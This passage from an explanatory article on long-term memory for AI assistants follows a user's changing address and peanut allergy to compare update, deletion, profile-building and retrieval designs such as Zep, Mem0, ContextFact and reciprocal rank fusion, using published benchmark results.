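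The first date in the table is unreliable because Priya had presumably lived in Porto for some time before 3 March. Under Zep's prompt, the model dates a present-tense fact from the message that contains it, so the store has no address for her in February. Zep also gives priority to newer information when two facts conflict. This is sensible for a change of address, but a later misunderstanding can cause Zep to mark a fact as ended when it is still true.

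Closing one edge leaves the records that depend on it unchanged. Wang and colleagues store these dependencies so that their system can update the affected records too. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system marks the old fact as superseded, any claim it supported as needing verification, and any decision based on that claim as historical only. All of these records stay available for questions about the past. In a test with 300 questions, switching off these linked updates raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The test also supplied the dependencies, whereas a deployed system would have to find them in conversation.

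### Priya's address in three designs

The table compares three stores after the August conversation. The overwriting store replaced Porto with Ghent, the append-only store added Ghent as a new record, and the third closed the Porto record, as Zep does.

| Design | Where does she live? | Where did she live in March? | Which city did the store give on 10 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Ghent | No answer, or Ghent by mistake | No answer |
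| Append-only | Ghent, if the reader sees both records and prefers the newer one | Porto, if the records have dates | Porto, if the records show when the system saved them |
| Time-stamped closing | Ghent | Porto | Porto |

Overwriting makes it easy to answer where Priya lives now, because only one city is left in the store. But a reader that finds only "Priya lives in Ghent" may give Ghent as the answer for March too. An append-only store keeps everything needed to answer both questions, but the reader has to compare the entries every time someone asks.

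Closing the old record works for all three questions when the model detects the contradiction and gets the dates right. If it misses the contradiction, both records stay open and the store behaves like an append-only one. The model answering the question also has to use the dates. On LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, Zep did slightly better than the full history with GPT-4o and slightly worse with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble with Zep's dates.

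### Mem0's change to adding only

In April 2026 Mem0 dropped three of its four operations. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a version that extracts facts in one model call and adds them to the store without changing or deleting anything. The extracting model still receives related memories so that it can avoid repeating them, and a later step removes duplicates.

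The company gives two reasons for removing the old system's second model call, which compared new facts with stored ones. Removing it cut extraction time roughly in half. The call also destroyed information, because updates sometimes erased important parts of the original fact and deletions sometimes removed facts that became relevant later. In the company's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and the agent needs both records to understand that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

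This moves the work of resolving contradictions from write time to read time. To help, the current version makes a separate pass over each new memory to record when the event happened, whether it is ongoing, and the memory's type, such as a state or a plan. At read time, the system ranks memories higher if their dates suit the question, but it doesn't filter out the others. Mem0 acknowledges in its documentation that similar older facts can still appear beside newer ones.

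The company's score on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions rose from 79.5% to 93.6% with the April version. That version also introduced a new retrieval method and began giving the assistant's own statements equal weight, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from adding new facts without replacing old ones. Still, the result shows that a system can keep old facts and score high on questions about current ones.

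### What happens when old facts stay in view

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an outdated fact. They used 74 questions from a benchmark of numbered statements, in which a later statement replaces an earlier one about the same thing. For each question, they gave a model either the current fact and three unrelated statements, or the current fact, the outdated fact and two unrelated statements. In the prompt, they explained that higher-numbered statements were newer.

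Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly when the outdated fact was absent. When it was present, their accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8% respectively, and every wrong answer was the outdated value. In a separate test, increasing the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the text always included the current fact.

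These figures probably overstate the danger for a store of personal facts. The benchmark's outdated statements often match what a model learned in training, and the updates contradict that knowledge. For example, one update replaces Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. Training gives a model no similar bias toward Porto. Both models tested are also small by current standards, and the larger one performed much better.

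*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that use tools. When they retrieved both an old and a new value, they averaged the two, asked which was right, or picked the old one. The paper provisionally advises overwriting facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. It also notes that the retrieved records had no dates or sources to help an agent choose between them, so the result is stronger evidence against appending undated records than against appending in general.

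*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in an experiment with no conversation or language model. A program chose a tool for each of 160 tasks per run, while its memory recorded which tool had worked for which kind of task. During one phase of 40 tasks, the right tools changed without warning. After this reversal, the program succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with an append-only memory, compared with 30.9% with no memory.

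Overwriting also scored 21.0%. It replaced a record only after a different tool had succeeded, so outdated records stayed in place as they did in the append-only store. The experiment shows that acting on an outdated record can be worse than having no record, but it gives no reason to prefer overwriting to appending.

The method that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues propose withdraws a record once enough evidence has built up against it. It estimates how likely a record is to be valid with the formula

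*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

where *s* is the number of observations that support the record and *f* is the number that contradict it. The system withdraws a record when *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with four confirmations would need eleven contradictions to get there. A second rule therefore looks only at recent outcomes, and withdraws the record if fewer than 34% of them were successes. Withdrawn records go into an archive, and later evidence can bring them back. This method succeeded on 95.0% of tasks during the reversal.

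In another simulation, on user preferences, append-only memory scored 13.8% after a reversal, compared with 83.7% for no memory. Across all phases, the best version of the proposed method did not differ significantly from no memory, so remembering old preferences added little in this simulation even when the system managed them well.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to Priya's case, because it used a language model and each change was stated outright. DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions correctly with an append-only store and 89.0% with either an overwriting store or the proposed method. This is good evidence for hiding old facts when a question is about the present. But the experiment used the same benchmark as Poikarayil and colleagues, so the reservation about facts that contradict a model's training applies here too. It also included no questions about the past,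 which overwriting would have failed.

The advantage also disappeared in harder versions of the benchmark. With the longest history, the proposed method answered no questions correctly, while the append-only store answered 35.0%. On questions that needed several facts, both scored 8% or less. The method depends on recognising that two records are about the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels that identify a record's subject, success in the tool simulation fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In conversation, a system would have to infer that "my flat in Porto" and "I'm based in Ghent now" both concern where Priya lives.

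### Storing competing conclusions

The designs so far treat each stored fact as either current or outdated. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps competing conclusions and gives each a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, an agent's requests to an online service time out several times. If the agent stores "the service has failed", it stops using the service and never finds out that the problem was temporary.

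When new evidence supports a stored conclusion, the system raises its score:

*p*_new = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), 0.99)

In this formula, *p* is the current score and *e* is the strength of the new evidence, as estimated by a language model. The formula multiplies the remaining doubts and subtracts the product from 1. If *p* and *e* are both 0.7, the doubts are both 0.3, and the new score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The score cannot exceed 0.99, so no conclusion ever becomes certain. When evidence supports a competing conclusion, the system lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25 and archives the earlier score. The reader receives the retrieved conclusions with their scores.

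Suppose "Priya lives in Porto" has a score of 0.9, and in July the model treats the lease as weak evidence, with a strength of 0.4, that she lives in Ghent. New conclusions always start between 0.7 and 0.9, so Ghent enters at 0.7 and Porto drops to 0.25, even though the evidence for Ghent is weak. But Porto is still in the store, and if Priya mentions the next day that she is at home there, evidence of strength 0.9 raises Porto to 0.925 and Ghent drops to 0.25. These rules make a wrong conclusion easy to correct but do little to prevent one.

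The scores aren't true probabilities, since in the example the scores for two incompatible homes add up to more than 1. Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores for ranking and updating.

On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, Belief Memory averaged an F1 score of 42.4. Mem0 averaged 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 in its own published results, so Belief Memory's lead is either 7.2 points or 1.4 points. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent with Belief Memory completed 59% of tasks, compared with 54% with the next best method and 22% with no memory.

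Liao and colleagues also replaced the scored conclusions with single ones, and F1 on LoCoMo fell to 22.6. That is far below Mem0's score, and Mem0 also stores single conclusions, so the change probably disabled more than the scores. In a test more relevant to outdated facts, they planted false conclusions in the ALFWorld memory, and Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many as a store with single conclusions. It is still uncertain how well this result applies to changes in a person's life.

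### Wrong deletions and outdated facts

A system that removes facts too readily will lose true ones, and a cautious system will keep false ones. Suppose the probability that a stored fact is out of date is *p*, the cost of deleting it if it is still true is *W*, and the cost of keeping it if it is false is *S*. On average, deletion is the cheaper choice when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when

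*p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*)

If wrongly deleting a fact and wrongly keeping it would do equal harm, the system should delete the fact when it is more likely false than true. Wrongly deleting Priya's allergy could put her in hospital, while keeping it after she had outgrown it would only make her miss a few dishes. If the first harm is 99 times as bad as the second, the system should delete the record only when the probability that she has outgrown the allergy is above 99%. For her address, wrongly keeping the record may be worse, because an outdated address can send a parcel to the wrong country, whereas the system can ask her for a missing one.

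Closing a record rather than deleting it reduces *W*, because the agent can still find the fact and restore it. *W* doesn't fall to zero, since an agent that searches only current facts would still miss an allergy whose record was closed by mistake. The assistant still has to delete a record if Priya asks it to forget something.

Current models are poor at choosing what to delete. In *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of agents' work with users, an average of 84.1% of the deletions that open-weight models proposed were wrong, compared with 78.1% for proprietary models.

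In *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, Chen and Le (2026) measured both kinds of error. They took pairs of remarks from *STALE* and separated established changes from suggested ones. "Sold the sedan; I drive a hatchback now" establishes a change, but "Test-drove a hatchback today" only suggests one. Of the 179 pairs in their sample that *STALE* counts as changes, only 72 met their standard for an established change. A benchmark with just two labels would therefore reward a system for deleting many facts when a change was only suggested.

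They then tested several ways of deciding when to delete or replace a fact. Jev is a commercial model that makes quick decisions of this kind, and AnyJev is a similar tool for open-weight models.

| Method | Established changes retired (%) | Suggested changes retired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with a simple yes-or-no prompt | 93.1 | 39.2 |
| Jev with definitions and the earlier remark | 77.8 | 15.5 |
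| AnyJev with definitions and the earlier remark | 45.8 | 12.4 |
| Mem0's update step, using Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 8.2 |

None of these methods catches nearly all established changes without also acting on changes that were only suggested. Mem0's old update step made few wrong deletions but missed two thirds of the established changes, at least with this small model. The figures for suggested changes may be too favourable, because language models supplied most of the labels. Jev's more careful version retired the old fact in 48% of the 25 suggested changes that people labelled.

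Chen and Le recommend a third option for suggested changes, which is to keep the old fact and attach the new remark as pending evidence. For example, in July the store would still list Porto as Priya's home, with a note that she had signed a lease in Ghent, and the assistant could ask whether she was moving. Chen and Le haven't yet tested this in a complete memory system.

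## Building profiles of people and things

After Priya's August conversation, the assistant's store holds eight facts about her and her brother, but no single one is enough to choose a restaurant for her. The peanut allergy is in a record from March and the refused dinner is in another from July, so a search may find one and miss the other. An entity profile brings such facts together.

Building a profile takes three steps. The system decides which mentions refer to the same entity, gathers the facts linked to that entity, and has a model write down its attributes, its relationships and any tendencies the facts suggest. A mistake in the first step affects the other two. For example, if the system treats two people as one, the model will write a single profile that mixes facts about both.

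### Deciding which mentions refer to the same thing

People use different words for the same thing. Priya might call Tomas "my brother" in one conversation and "Tomas" in the next, and the marathon she mentioned in March might be "the race" in May. The same words can also refer to different things. Priya could have a colleague who is also called Tomas, or her brother could enter another marathon next year.

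A system that merged the two men called Tomas might tell Priya that her brother is vegetarian because her colleague is. If it failed to connect "my brother" with "Tomas", it would keep his training in one profile and his injury in another, and might report that he is still preparing for the race. A wrong merge is usually harder to undo than a missed one, because once a model has blended the facts into a paragraph, nobody can separate them reliably unless each statement links to its source.

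Comparing every pair of mentions soon takes a lot of computation, since *n* mentions make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 pairs for 200 mentions. A system can avoid most of this work by using a quick search to find likely matches and then using a model to check only those.

### How ContextFact builds an entity

*ContextFact* sets out the whole process, from the first mention to the finished profile:

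1. Fixed rules find relative dates such as "last Friday" and write the absolute date beside them.
2. A model reads a whole session and writes its facts, together with a list of the entities they describe. Each entry on the list has a name, a short description and links to the relevant facts.
3. The system searches the entities from earlier sessions for possible matches to each new entry. A model then either attaches the entry to an existing entity, whose name and description it updates, or creates a new one.
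4. After the last session, a model sorts the entities into a tree of topics, at most three levels deep. Entities at the end of the same branch form a group for review.
5. For each group, a model reads the original dialogue behind the linked facts. It merges entities that are the same, splits those that combine different things, and writes the final version of each.

The search in step 3 compares names and descriptions. On LoCoMo, an earlier entity *e* counts as a possible match for a new entry *r* if

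cos(*r*, *e*) ≥ 0.60 or BM25(*r*, *e*) ≥ 6

An entity can qualify by either meaning or shared words alone. The system ignores the two speakers' names when it compares keywords.

The matching prompt states that a shared topic, owner or date doesn't make two entries the same. A plan and its completion can be stages of one project, while two occurrences of a regular activity are separate. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour one match, the model has to create a new entity. This rule makes missed matches more likely than wrong merges, but the final step can still repair missed matches.

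In Priya's case, the March session would produce an entry for the marathon Tomas is training for, and the May session would produce one for the race he withdrew from. The entries have different names, but their descriptions should be similar enough for the search to match them. The model should then treat the training and the withdrawal as stages of one plan. If Tomas entered a marathon in 2027, that race would need its own entity.

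The finished entity has a name, a summary and a set of records, each covering one aspect or event. Each record links to the facts whose source dialogue supports it. When two accounts conflict, the model keeps both and notes who gave them or when, unless the dialogue resolves the conflict. The prompt also states that a later remark doesn't by itself prove that something has changed. This is more cautious than Zep's policy of prioritizing newer information.

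Rereading the dialogue lets the model restore details that extraction dropped. If the extractor recorded only that Tomas was injured, the last step could add that he injured his knee.

ContextFact doesn't build a profile of the user. Its prompt excludes the two speakers as entities and allows only specific things connected with them, such as an object, event, activity or project. Tomas, the marathon and the home in Ghent could become entities, but Priya's allergy would probably remain an ordinary fact.

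The researchers tested the final step by comparing three versions that started from the same provisional entities. The table shows the percentage of 1,540 LoCoMo answers that the judge marked correct.

| Entities given to the reader | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional, without the final step | 85.32 | 86.10 |
| Rebuilt from the extracted facts | 85.84 | 86.36 |
| Rebuilt from the original dialogue | 86.49 | 87.27 |

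Returning to the original dialogue gave the best result with both models, but compared with rebuilding from facts, it gave only 10 more correct answers with Qwen and 14 more with GPT-4.1-mini. On multi-hop questions, Qwen scored 84.0% with the dialogue and 80.1% with the facts, while GPT-4.1-mini scored the same with both. The evidence favours returning to the dialogue but doesn't show that it makes much difference on this benchmark.

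### Fixed fields and prose

Profiles, like single facts, can follow a fixed schema or be written in prose. Google Cloud's *Memory Profiles* describes the fixed-schema approach in Memory Bank, a service for developers building their own agents. A model extracts only information that fits the developer's schema. The system fills an empty field directly. If the field already has a value, a model determines how to combine the old information with the new. The system also keeps each field's earlier values and the context behind each change.

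The main advantage of a profile with fixed fields is speed, because the agent can load the whole profile at the start of a conversation without a search. The fields also give every profile the same layout, which makes the profiles easy for other programs to use.

A profile with fixed fields can record a guess as if it were a fact, as an example from Google Cloud shows. A user asks, "Do you have any career recommendations for students that specialize in Python?" The system then records Python as one of the user's tools and "student" as the user's job status. The user stated neither, and a teacher or careers adviser could have asked the same question. The job status field allows only unemployed, part-time, full-time and student, so it can't record that someone is probably a student, or is a student who also works part-time.

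Prose can express such a doubt, as well as a reason or an exception. For Priya, it could say that she refuses restaurants that can't vouch for their kitchens, probably because of her allergy. But as with free-text facts, omissions are hard to detect and each rewrite can lose a detail.

Many designs fall between the two. ContextFact's records are short pieces of prose with links to their evidence, and AtomMem attaches dates and sources to individual statements about a user.

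### Updating a profile and rebuilding it

AtomMem updates its profiles at the end of each session. During extraction, the model marks facts that may reveal something lasting about a person, such as a preference or habit, and puts them in a queue. Yao and colleagues store each profile entry as a statement about one user, with its embedding, keywords, supporting facts, earlier versions and the date from which it applies.

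For each queued fact, the system retrieves the five most similar entries about the same person. It scores them by

*S* = 0.7 × cos + 0.3 × *J*

where cos is the cosine similarity of the embeddings and *J* is the number of keywords the two share, divided by the number of different keywords they have in total. Suppose the keywords of one record are "Priya", "home" and "Porto", and those of another are "Priya", "home" and "Ghent". They share two of four, so *J* is 0.5. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.56 + 0.15, or 0.71.

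A model then chooses whether to discard the fact as redundant, change the current entry, correct an earlier version or create a new entry. On 20 August, it would replace "Priya lives in Porto" with "Priya lives in Ghent" and move the old statement into the history with its dates. If Priya later mentioned that she had moved to Porto in 2019, the model could correct the history without changing her current address. For a question about May, the system retrieves the version that was valid in May.

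Profiles seem to help AtomMem, since removing them lowered its accuracy on LoCoMo's single-hop questions from 78.5% to 68.7%. TriMem, the system in *Rethinking How to Remember*, also stores profiles alongside its facts and the original dialogue.

*VikingMem* (Fu, Chen and colleagues) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs commercially. The system stores events, which are dated records of single occurrences, and uses them to update entities such as a user profile. The developer chooses which events affect each field of an entity and which operator combines them.

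Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, divides these operators into two groups. SUM, COUNT, MAX and AVG are ordinary calculations, so the system doesn't depend on a language model's arithmetic. A tutoring program can use them to record how many questions a pupil has answered correctly on each topic. Operators in the other group use a language model. LLM_MERGE, for example, combines pieces of text into one description.

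A count can help check a description. COUNT would show that Priya has refused one dinner, which is very little evidence of a habit. LLM_MERGE is more likely to generalise. In Volcengine's example, it combines "likes geometry" and "interested in algebra" into the statement that the user is interested in mathematics. This is shorter and easier to use, but it also covers statistics, which the user never mentioned.

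VikingMem can also update part of a text field without rewriting the whole field. The extracting model writes the text to find and its replacement, and a program replaces the closest match in the old text. If the match is right, the rest of the field stays unchanged, so a change of address can't remove "even traces" from the sentence about peanuts.

AtomMem and VikingMem both update profiles incrementally, so each new version starts from the old one. This uses fewer tokens than rebuilding the profile from the dialogue, but an early mistake can persist through every later update. Rebuilding gives the model a chance to correct it. If a user has 50 sessions of 1,000 tokens each, reading every session once takes 50,000 tokens. Rebuilding the profile from the full history after every session takes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000, or 1,275,000 tokens. Rebuilding after every tenth session takes 150,000.

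A live assistant could therefore update a profile after each session and rebuild it occasionally. ContextFact does not establish when to rebuild, because it uses benchmark conversations, which have a definite end, and rebuilds after the last session.

### What Priya said and what her profile infers

Many profiles contain judgements as well as facts. An influential early example is the reflection step in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which simulated the inhabitants of a small town. Each character had a store of observations. When enough important ones had built up, a model wrote questions about them, retrieved relevant records and drew general conclusions, with pointers to the evidence. The system saved these conclusions beside the observations, so later reflections could build on earlier ones, including any that were wrong.

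The table shows a profile of Priya, with two judgements that a model might add to her own statements.

| Statement | Basis | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Priya has lived in Ghent since 1 August 2026. In March she lived in Porto. | Stated | 3 March, 20 August |
| She is allergic to peanuts, even in traces. | Stated | 3 March |
| Her brother Tomas hurt his knee and withdrew from a marathon. | Stated | 3 March, 13 May |
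| She refused a dinner because the restaurant could not vouch for its kitchen. | Stated | 2 July |
| She is strict about allergen risk. | Inferred | 3 March, 2 July |
| She dislikes restaurants. | Over-generalised | 2 July |

The judgement that she is strict about allergen risk is reasonable but uncertain. It is based on two remarks and assumes she was worried about peanuts, when she might have been worried about hygiene. If the assistant acted on it by asking a restaurant about peanuts before booking, the question would at worst be unnecessary.

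The entry "She dislikes restaurants" treats one refusal as a general attitude and omits the reason for it. Priya might have gone to the dinner if the restaurant had been able to reassure her. An assistant that relied on this entry could stop suggesting restaurants altogether, and Priya might never learn why. The mistake would then be hard to correct because she would have fewer chances to show that she enjoys eating out.

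The column that gives the basis of each statement helps the system decide what to revise when new information arrives. Suppose Priya mentions in September that she ate at a street market. The system should reconsider how strict she is, but it has no reason to doubt the allergy. A prose profile that says "Priya is allergic to peanuts and strict about allergen risk" doesn't show that the two statements have different bases, so a model revising the sentence might weaken both.

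### How often stored memories go beyond the evidence

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in real use. Eighty ChatGPT users requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. Sixty-five of the histories contained saved memories, 2,050 in all. For each memory, GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported it.

| Rating | Share of memories (%) |
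|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77 |
| Logically inferred | 14 |
| Weakly supported | 5 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4 |

About 9% of the memories, or nearly three per person on average, therefore had weak support or none. Two of the researchers rated 50 memories themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since people can ask about a band for other reasons. Another user wanted cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. GPT-4o classified this as a logical inference.

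The study's summary reports a more favorable figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. But this figure measures shared words, so like F1, it can give a false statement a high score. The ratings are better evidence of accuracy.

GPT-4o's ratings may overstate or understate the true error rate. Some memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access, so a few of the apparent errors may be correct. But the evidence it received also included earlier saved memories, and one false memory could make a later one look well supported. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 3.4 with only the message that triggered the memory. Legitimate context from earlier messages probably explains much of that gap, but the study doesn't separate it from support that came only from other memories.

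The 9% also doesn't apply to synthesised profiles, because it comes from memories that were mostly short, separate entries. A model that writes a profile combines many remarks and has more opportunities to generalise.

Many of the memories were hard to verify. Dash and colleagues found that 52% described something about the user's mind, most often a desire or a goal. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A fear like this is harder to confirm than an address because it may be mild, temporary or limited to one conversation.

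OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save health information unless the user asked it to, yet the researchers found that it had saved some for 35% of participants. Priya's allergy is also health information, and it may be the most useful thing her assistant can remember. A strict filter would protect her privacy, but it would make the assistant's restaurant suggestions more dangerous.

Profiles of other people can contain similar errors. *ContextFact* examines nine open-domain LoCoMo questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly from facts alone but incorrectly when it also received entities. In one conversation, James tells John that he has brought souvenirs for him and "your Jill". The dialogue never clarifies Jill's relationship to John, and the extracted fact kept the ambiguous wording. But the entity described her as an acquaintance, and Qwen repeated that. The benchmark's reference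 answer is that she is most likely John's partner.

In seven of the nine cases, the material still contained the necessary clues, but Qwen failed to use them. For example, one entity included the fact that a man called Tim regularly read fantasy. When asked whether Tim would enjoy C. S. Lewis, who wrote fantasy, Qwen replied that he wouldn't because he preferred fantasy. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all seven questions correctly from the same material. A profile can therefore distract a weaker model even when its contents are accurate.

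### ChatGPT's synthesised profile

ChatGPT's memory has moved from separate entries toward a prose profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages:

- **April 2024:** ChatGPT began to keep saved memories, a list of entries that it wrote during conversations. They tended to go out of date.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and builds memories from them. It supplemented the saved memories but wasn't good enough to replace them.
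- **June 2026:** A new version of dreaming became the basis of the whole system. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has learned about them and correct it.

OpenAI writes that the first version depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues found an explicit instruction behind only 4% of saved memories, so most of the cues must have been of another kind. They searched for instructions using phrases such as "remember" and "note that". This search could have missed some requests, particularly since many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, but missed requests are unlikely to account for the other 96%.

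The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the new profile as connected prose in categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI evaluates it against three aims. The memory should carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. The Decoder reports OpenAI's scores:

| Aim | Example | Earlier scores (%) | June 2026 (%) |
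|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | Recommending equipment that fits the user's camera | 41.5 in 2024, 67.9 in 2025 | 82.8 |
| Follow preferences | Suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 31.4 in an earlier version | 71.3 |
| Stay current | Recognising that a trip has ended | 52.2 in 2025 | 75.1 |

The improvement is large, but the system still fails more than a quarter of the preference tests. OpenAI counts constraints such as a vegetarian diet as preferences, and allergies would presumably count too. A single average can't show whether ChatGPT handles these serious constraints more reliably than a preference for quiet restaurants.

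Scores on these three aims don't directly measure how often the profile contains something false about the user. They might still rise if a system recalled more facts and followed more preferences but also made more unfounded inferences.

The third aim requires some inference in any case. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Such an update will usually be right, and it prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country, but it will be wrong if the plan fell through. If Priya had said in March that Tomas would run a marathon in June, and had never mentioned his injury, the same kind of update would record that he ran it. "Tomas planned to run a marathon in June" would be just as current and would not go beyond what she had said.

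OpenAI also reduced the computing power needed to serve the new system to free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them dreaming for the first time.

Claude and Gemini also carry information from one conversation to another. Google's documented design with fixed fields is Memory Bank, a product for developers, and the Gemini app may work differently.

ChatGPT's users can mark an entry in the summary for correction or tell the system not to mention it again, so Priya could correct "dislikes restaurants" if it appeared there. But OpenAI describes the summary as showing the highlights of what ChatGPT knows, so some inferences may affect answers without appearing in it. A separate feature called memory sources helps with these by showing which information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer and letting the user edit or delete it, according to Engadget's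 *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Priya would still have no reason to look there until she noticed that something was missing from the suggestions.

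## Finding the right memory for a question

Suppose in October 2026 Priya writes to her assistant, "Book dinner for two near my flat on Friday." A good booking depends on three facts in the store: her move to Ghent, her peanut allergy and the dinner she refused in July. The assistant has to find the allergy even though her message doesn't mention it.

With so few records, the system could show the reader all of them. According to *PersistBench* (2026), the most widely deployed assistants with memory do this. Once a store holds thousands of facts, the system has to search for the relevant ones. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, changing the search method changed average accuracy on LoCoMo by 20 points.

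### Rewriting the question and searching

A person's message is often a poor search query. In Priya's request, "for two" matches nothing useful, and "my flat" has to become "Priya's home" to resemble the stored fact. Many systems therefore have a model rewrite the message as search terms. In an example from Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent turns "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into "Calvin motivation setbacks".

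Rewriting can also turn a time expression into a filter. If Priya asks what she said about Tomas in May, a model can convert "in May" into a range of dates, and the system then searches only records from those dates. Wu and colleagues tested this on LongMemEval's temporal questions. The filter raised recall, the share of the needed records that a search returns, by an average of 11.3% when each record was a single exchange and 6.8% when it was a whole session. The method needs a strong model. Llama 3.1 8B often invented time ranges or missed the time expression, and a wrong range excludes the right record from the search.

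The system then searches by meaning, by keyword or both. The choice of embedding model can greatly affect search by meaning. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), replacing MiniLM with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B raised accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 63.2% to 78.0%, although the score on another benchmark, BEAM-100K, hardly changed.

Keyword search often works better than its simplicity suggests. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 116 LongMemEval questions, giving them either embedding search or grep, a tool that finds exact patterns of text. When the results were put directly into the model's input, grep scored higher than embedding search in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by between 1.7 and 23.3 points. One of the agent programs also began every run with 15 results from an embedding search, so its grep scores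 reflect both methods.

When the software instead wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten combinations. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, grep's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. A comparison of search methods can therefore depend on how the agent receives the results.

### Merging the rankings

A system that uses both searches gets two rankings whose scores it can't compare directly. A cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while a BM25 score has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each record's position. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give the formula

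score = Σ 1 / (*k* + rank)

The sum covers all the rankings. They set the constant *k* to 60, and it is unrelated to the *k* in top-*k*. The table applies the formula to four records.

| Rank by meaning | Rank by keyword | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 | 0.0307 |
| 40 | 40 | 1/100 + 1/100 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | Not found | 1/62 | 0.0161 |

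The record in third place on both lists beats the one in first and tenth place because the formula gives higher scores to records that both searches rank fairly high. A larger *k* strengthens this effect. With *k* = 0, the record in first and tenth place would win by 1.10 to 0.67. The exact value of *k* seems to matter little. When Cormack and colleagues merged 30 rankings of documents, their measure of ranking quality was 0.2072 with *k* = 0, 0.2145 with *k* = 60 and 0.2098 with *k* = 500.

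The last row of the table shows a weakness. A record that only one search finds scores lower than a record ranked 40th on both lists. Priya's allergy could easily have this problem, since only the embedding search is likely to find it.

Wu and colleagues used extracted facts to help find the original passages. Joining each passage and its facts into a single text for searching raised recall by an average of 9.4%. This worked better than ranking the two separately and merging the ranks.

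### Reranking and choosing how much to show

The system can then rescore the leading candidates with a reranker. Embedding search processes the question and the record separately. A common type of reranker, the cross-encoder, processes them together, so it can pick up connections that embeddings miss. It is slower, and the system can't compute its scores in advance because they depend on the question, so the system runs it only on the records that the fast searches returned. Reranking might move the allergy from 40th place to second, but it can't recover a record that neither search found.

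Finally, the system decides how many records to pass to the reader. In *EnSIMem*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried several fixed limits on part of LoCoMo. Accuracy rose from 52.27% with one passage to 95.45% with eight, and larger limits did not improve it further. A flexible limit that depended on the question scored 96.59%. All their percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 88, so the flexible limit probably produced only one more correct answer than the best fixed limit.

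A system can also retrieve memories above a minimum similarity to the question instead of a fixed number of memories. In tests for *PersistBench*, a higher minimum kept more irrelevant memories out of the answers but caused more failures on tasks where a memory would have helped.

### Why a stored fact can stay unfound

Sometimes the question and the record describe the same thing in different words. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question is whether she would write one from a resort "far from where she grew up". The search returned two vaguer memories about postcards, although an embedding should connect "where she grew up" with "hometown". The model answered "Maybe", but the correct answer was no.

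A question can also need more facts than one search will find. Priya's request combines a place, a meal and a hidden medical constraint, and a single embedding has to represent all of it. *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) points out that one query often returns only part of the evidence. A fixed limit on how many memories are retrieved adds to the problem, because some questions need one memory and others need more than ten.

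The hardest facts to find are those that don't resemble the question. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes an agent that recalled its user's tree-nut allergy but failed to apply it when the user wanted to make macarons. Macarons usually contain almond flour, but neither the request nor the stored fact mentions almonds. *Jetriever* (2026) gives the example of a user who keeps lilies in the living room and asks about adopting a cat. Lilies are deadly to cats, and a current language model could make the connection if it were given both pieces of information, but it receives only the memories that the search retrieves, and the search relies on similarity.

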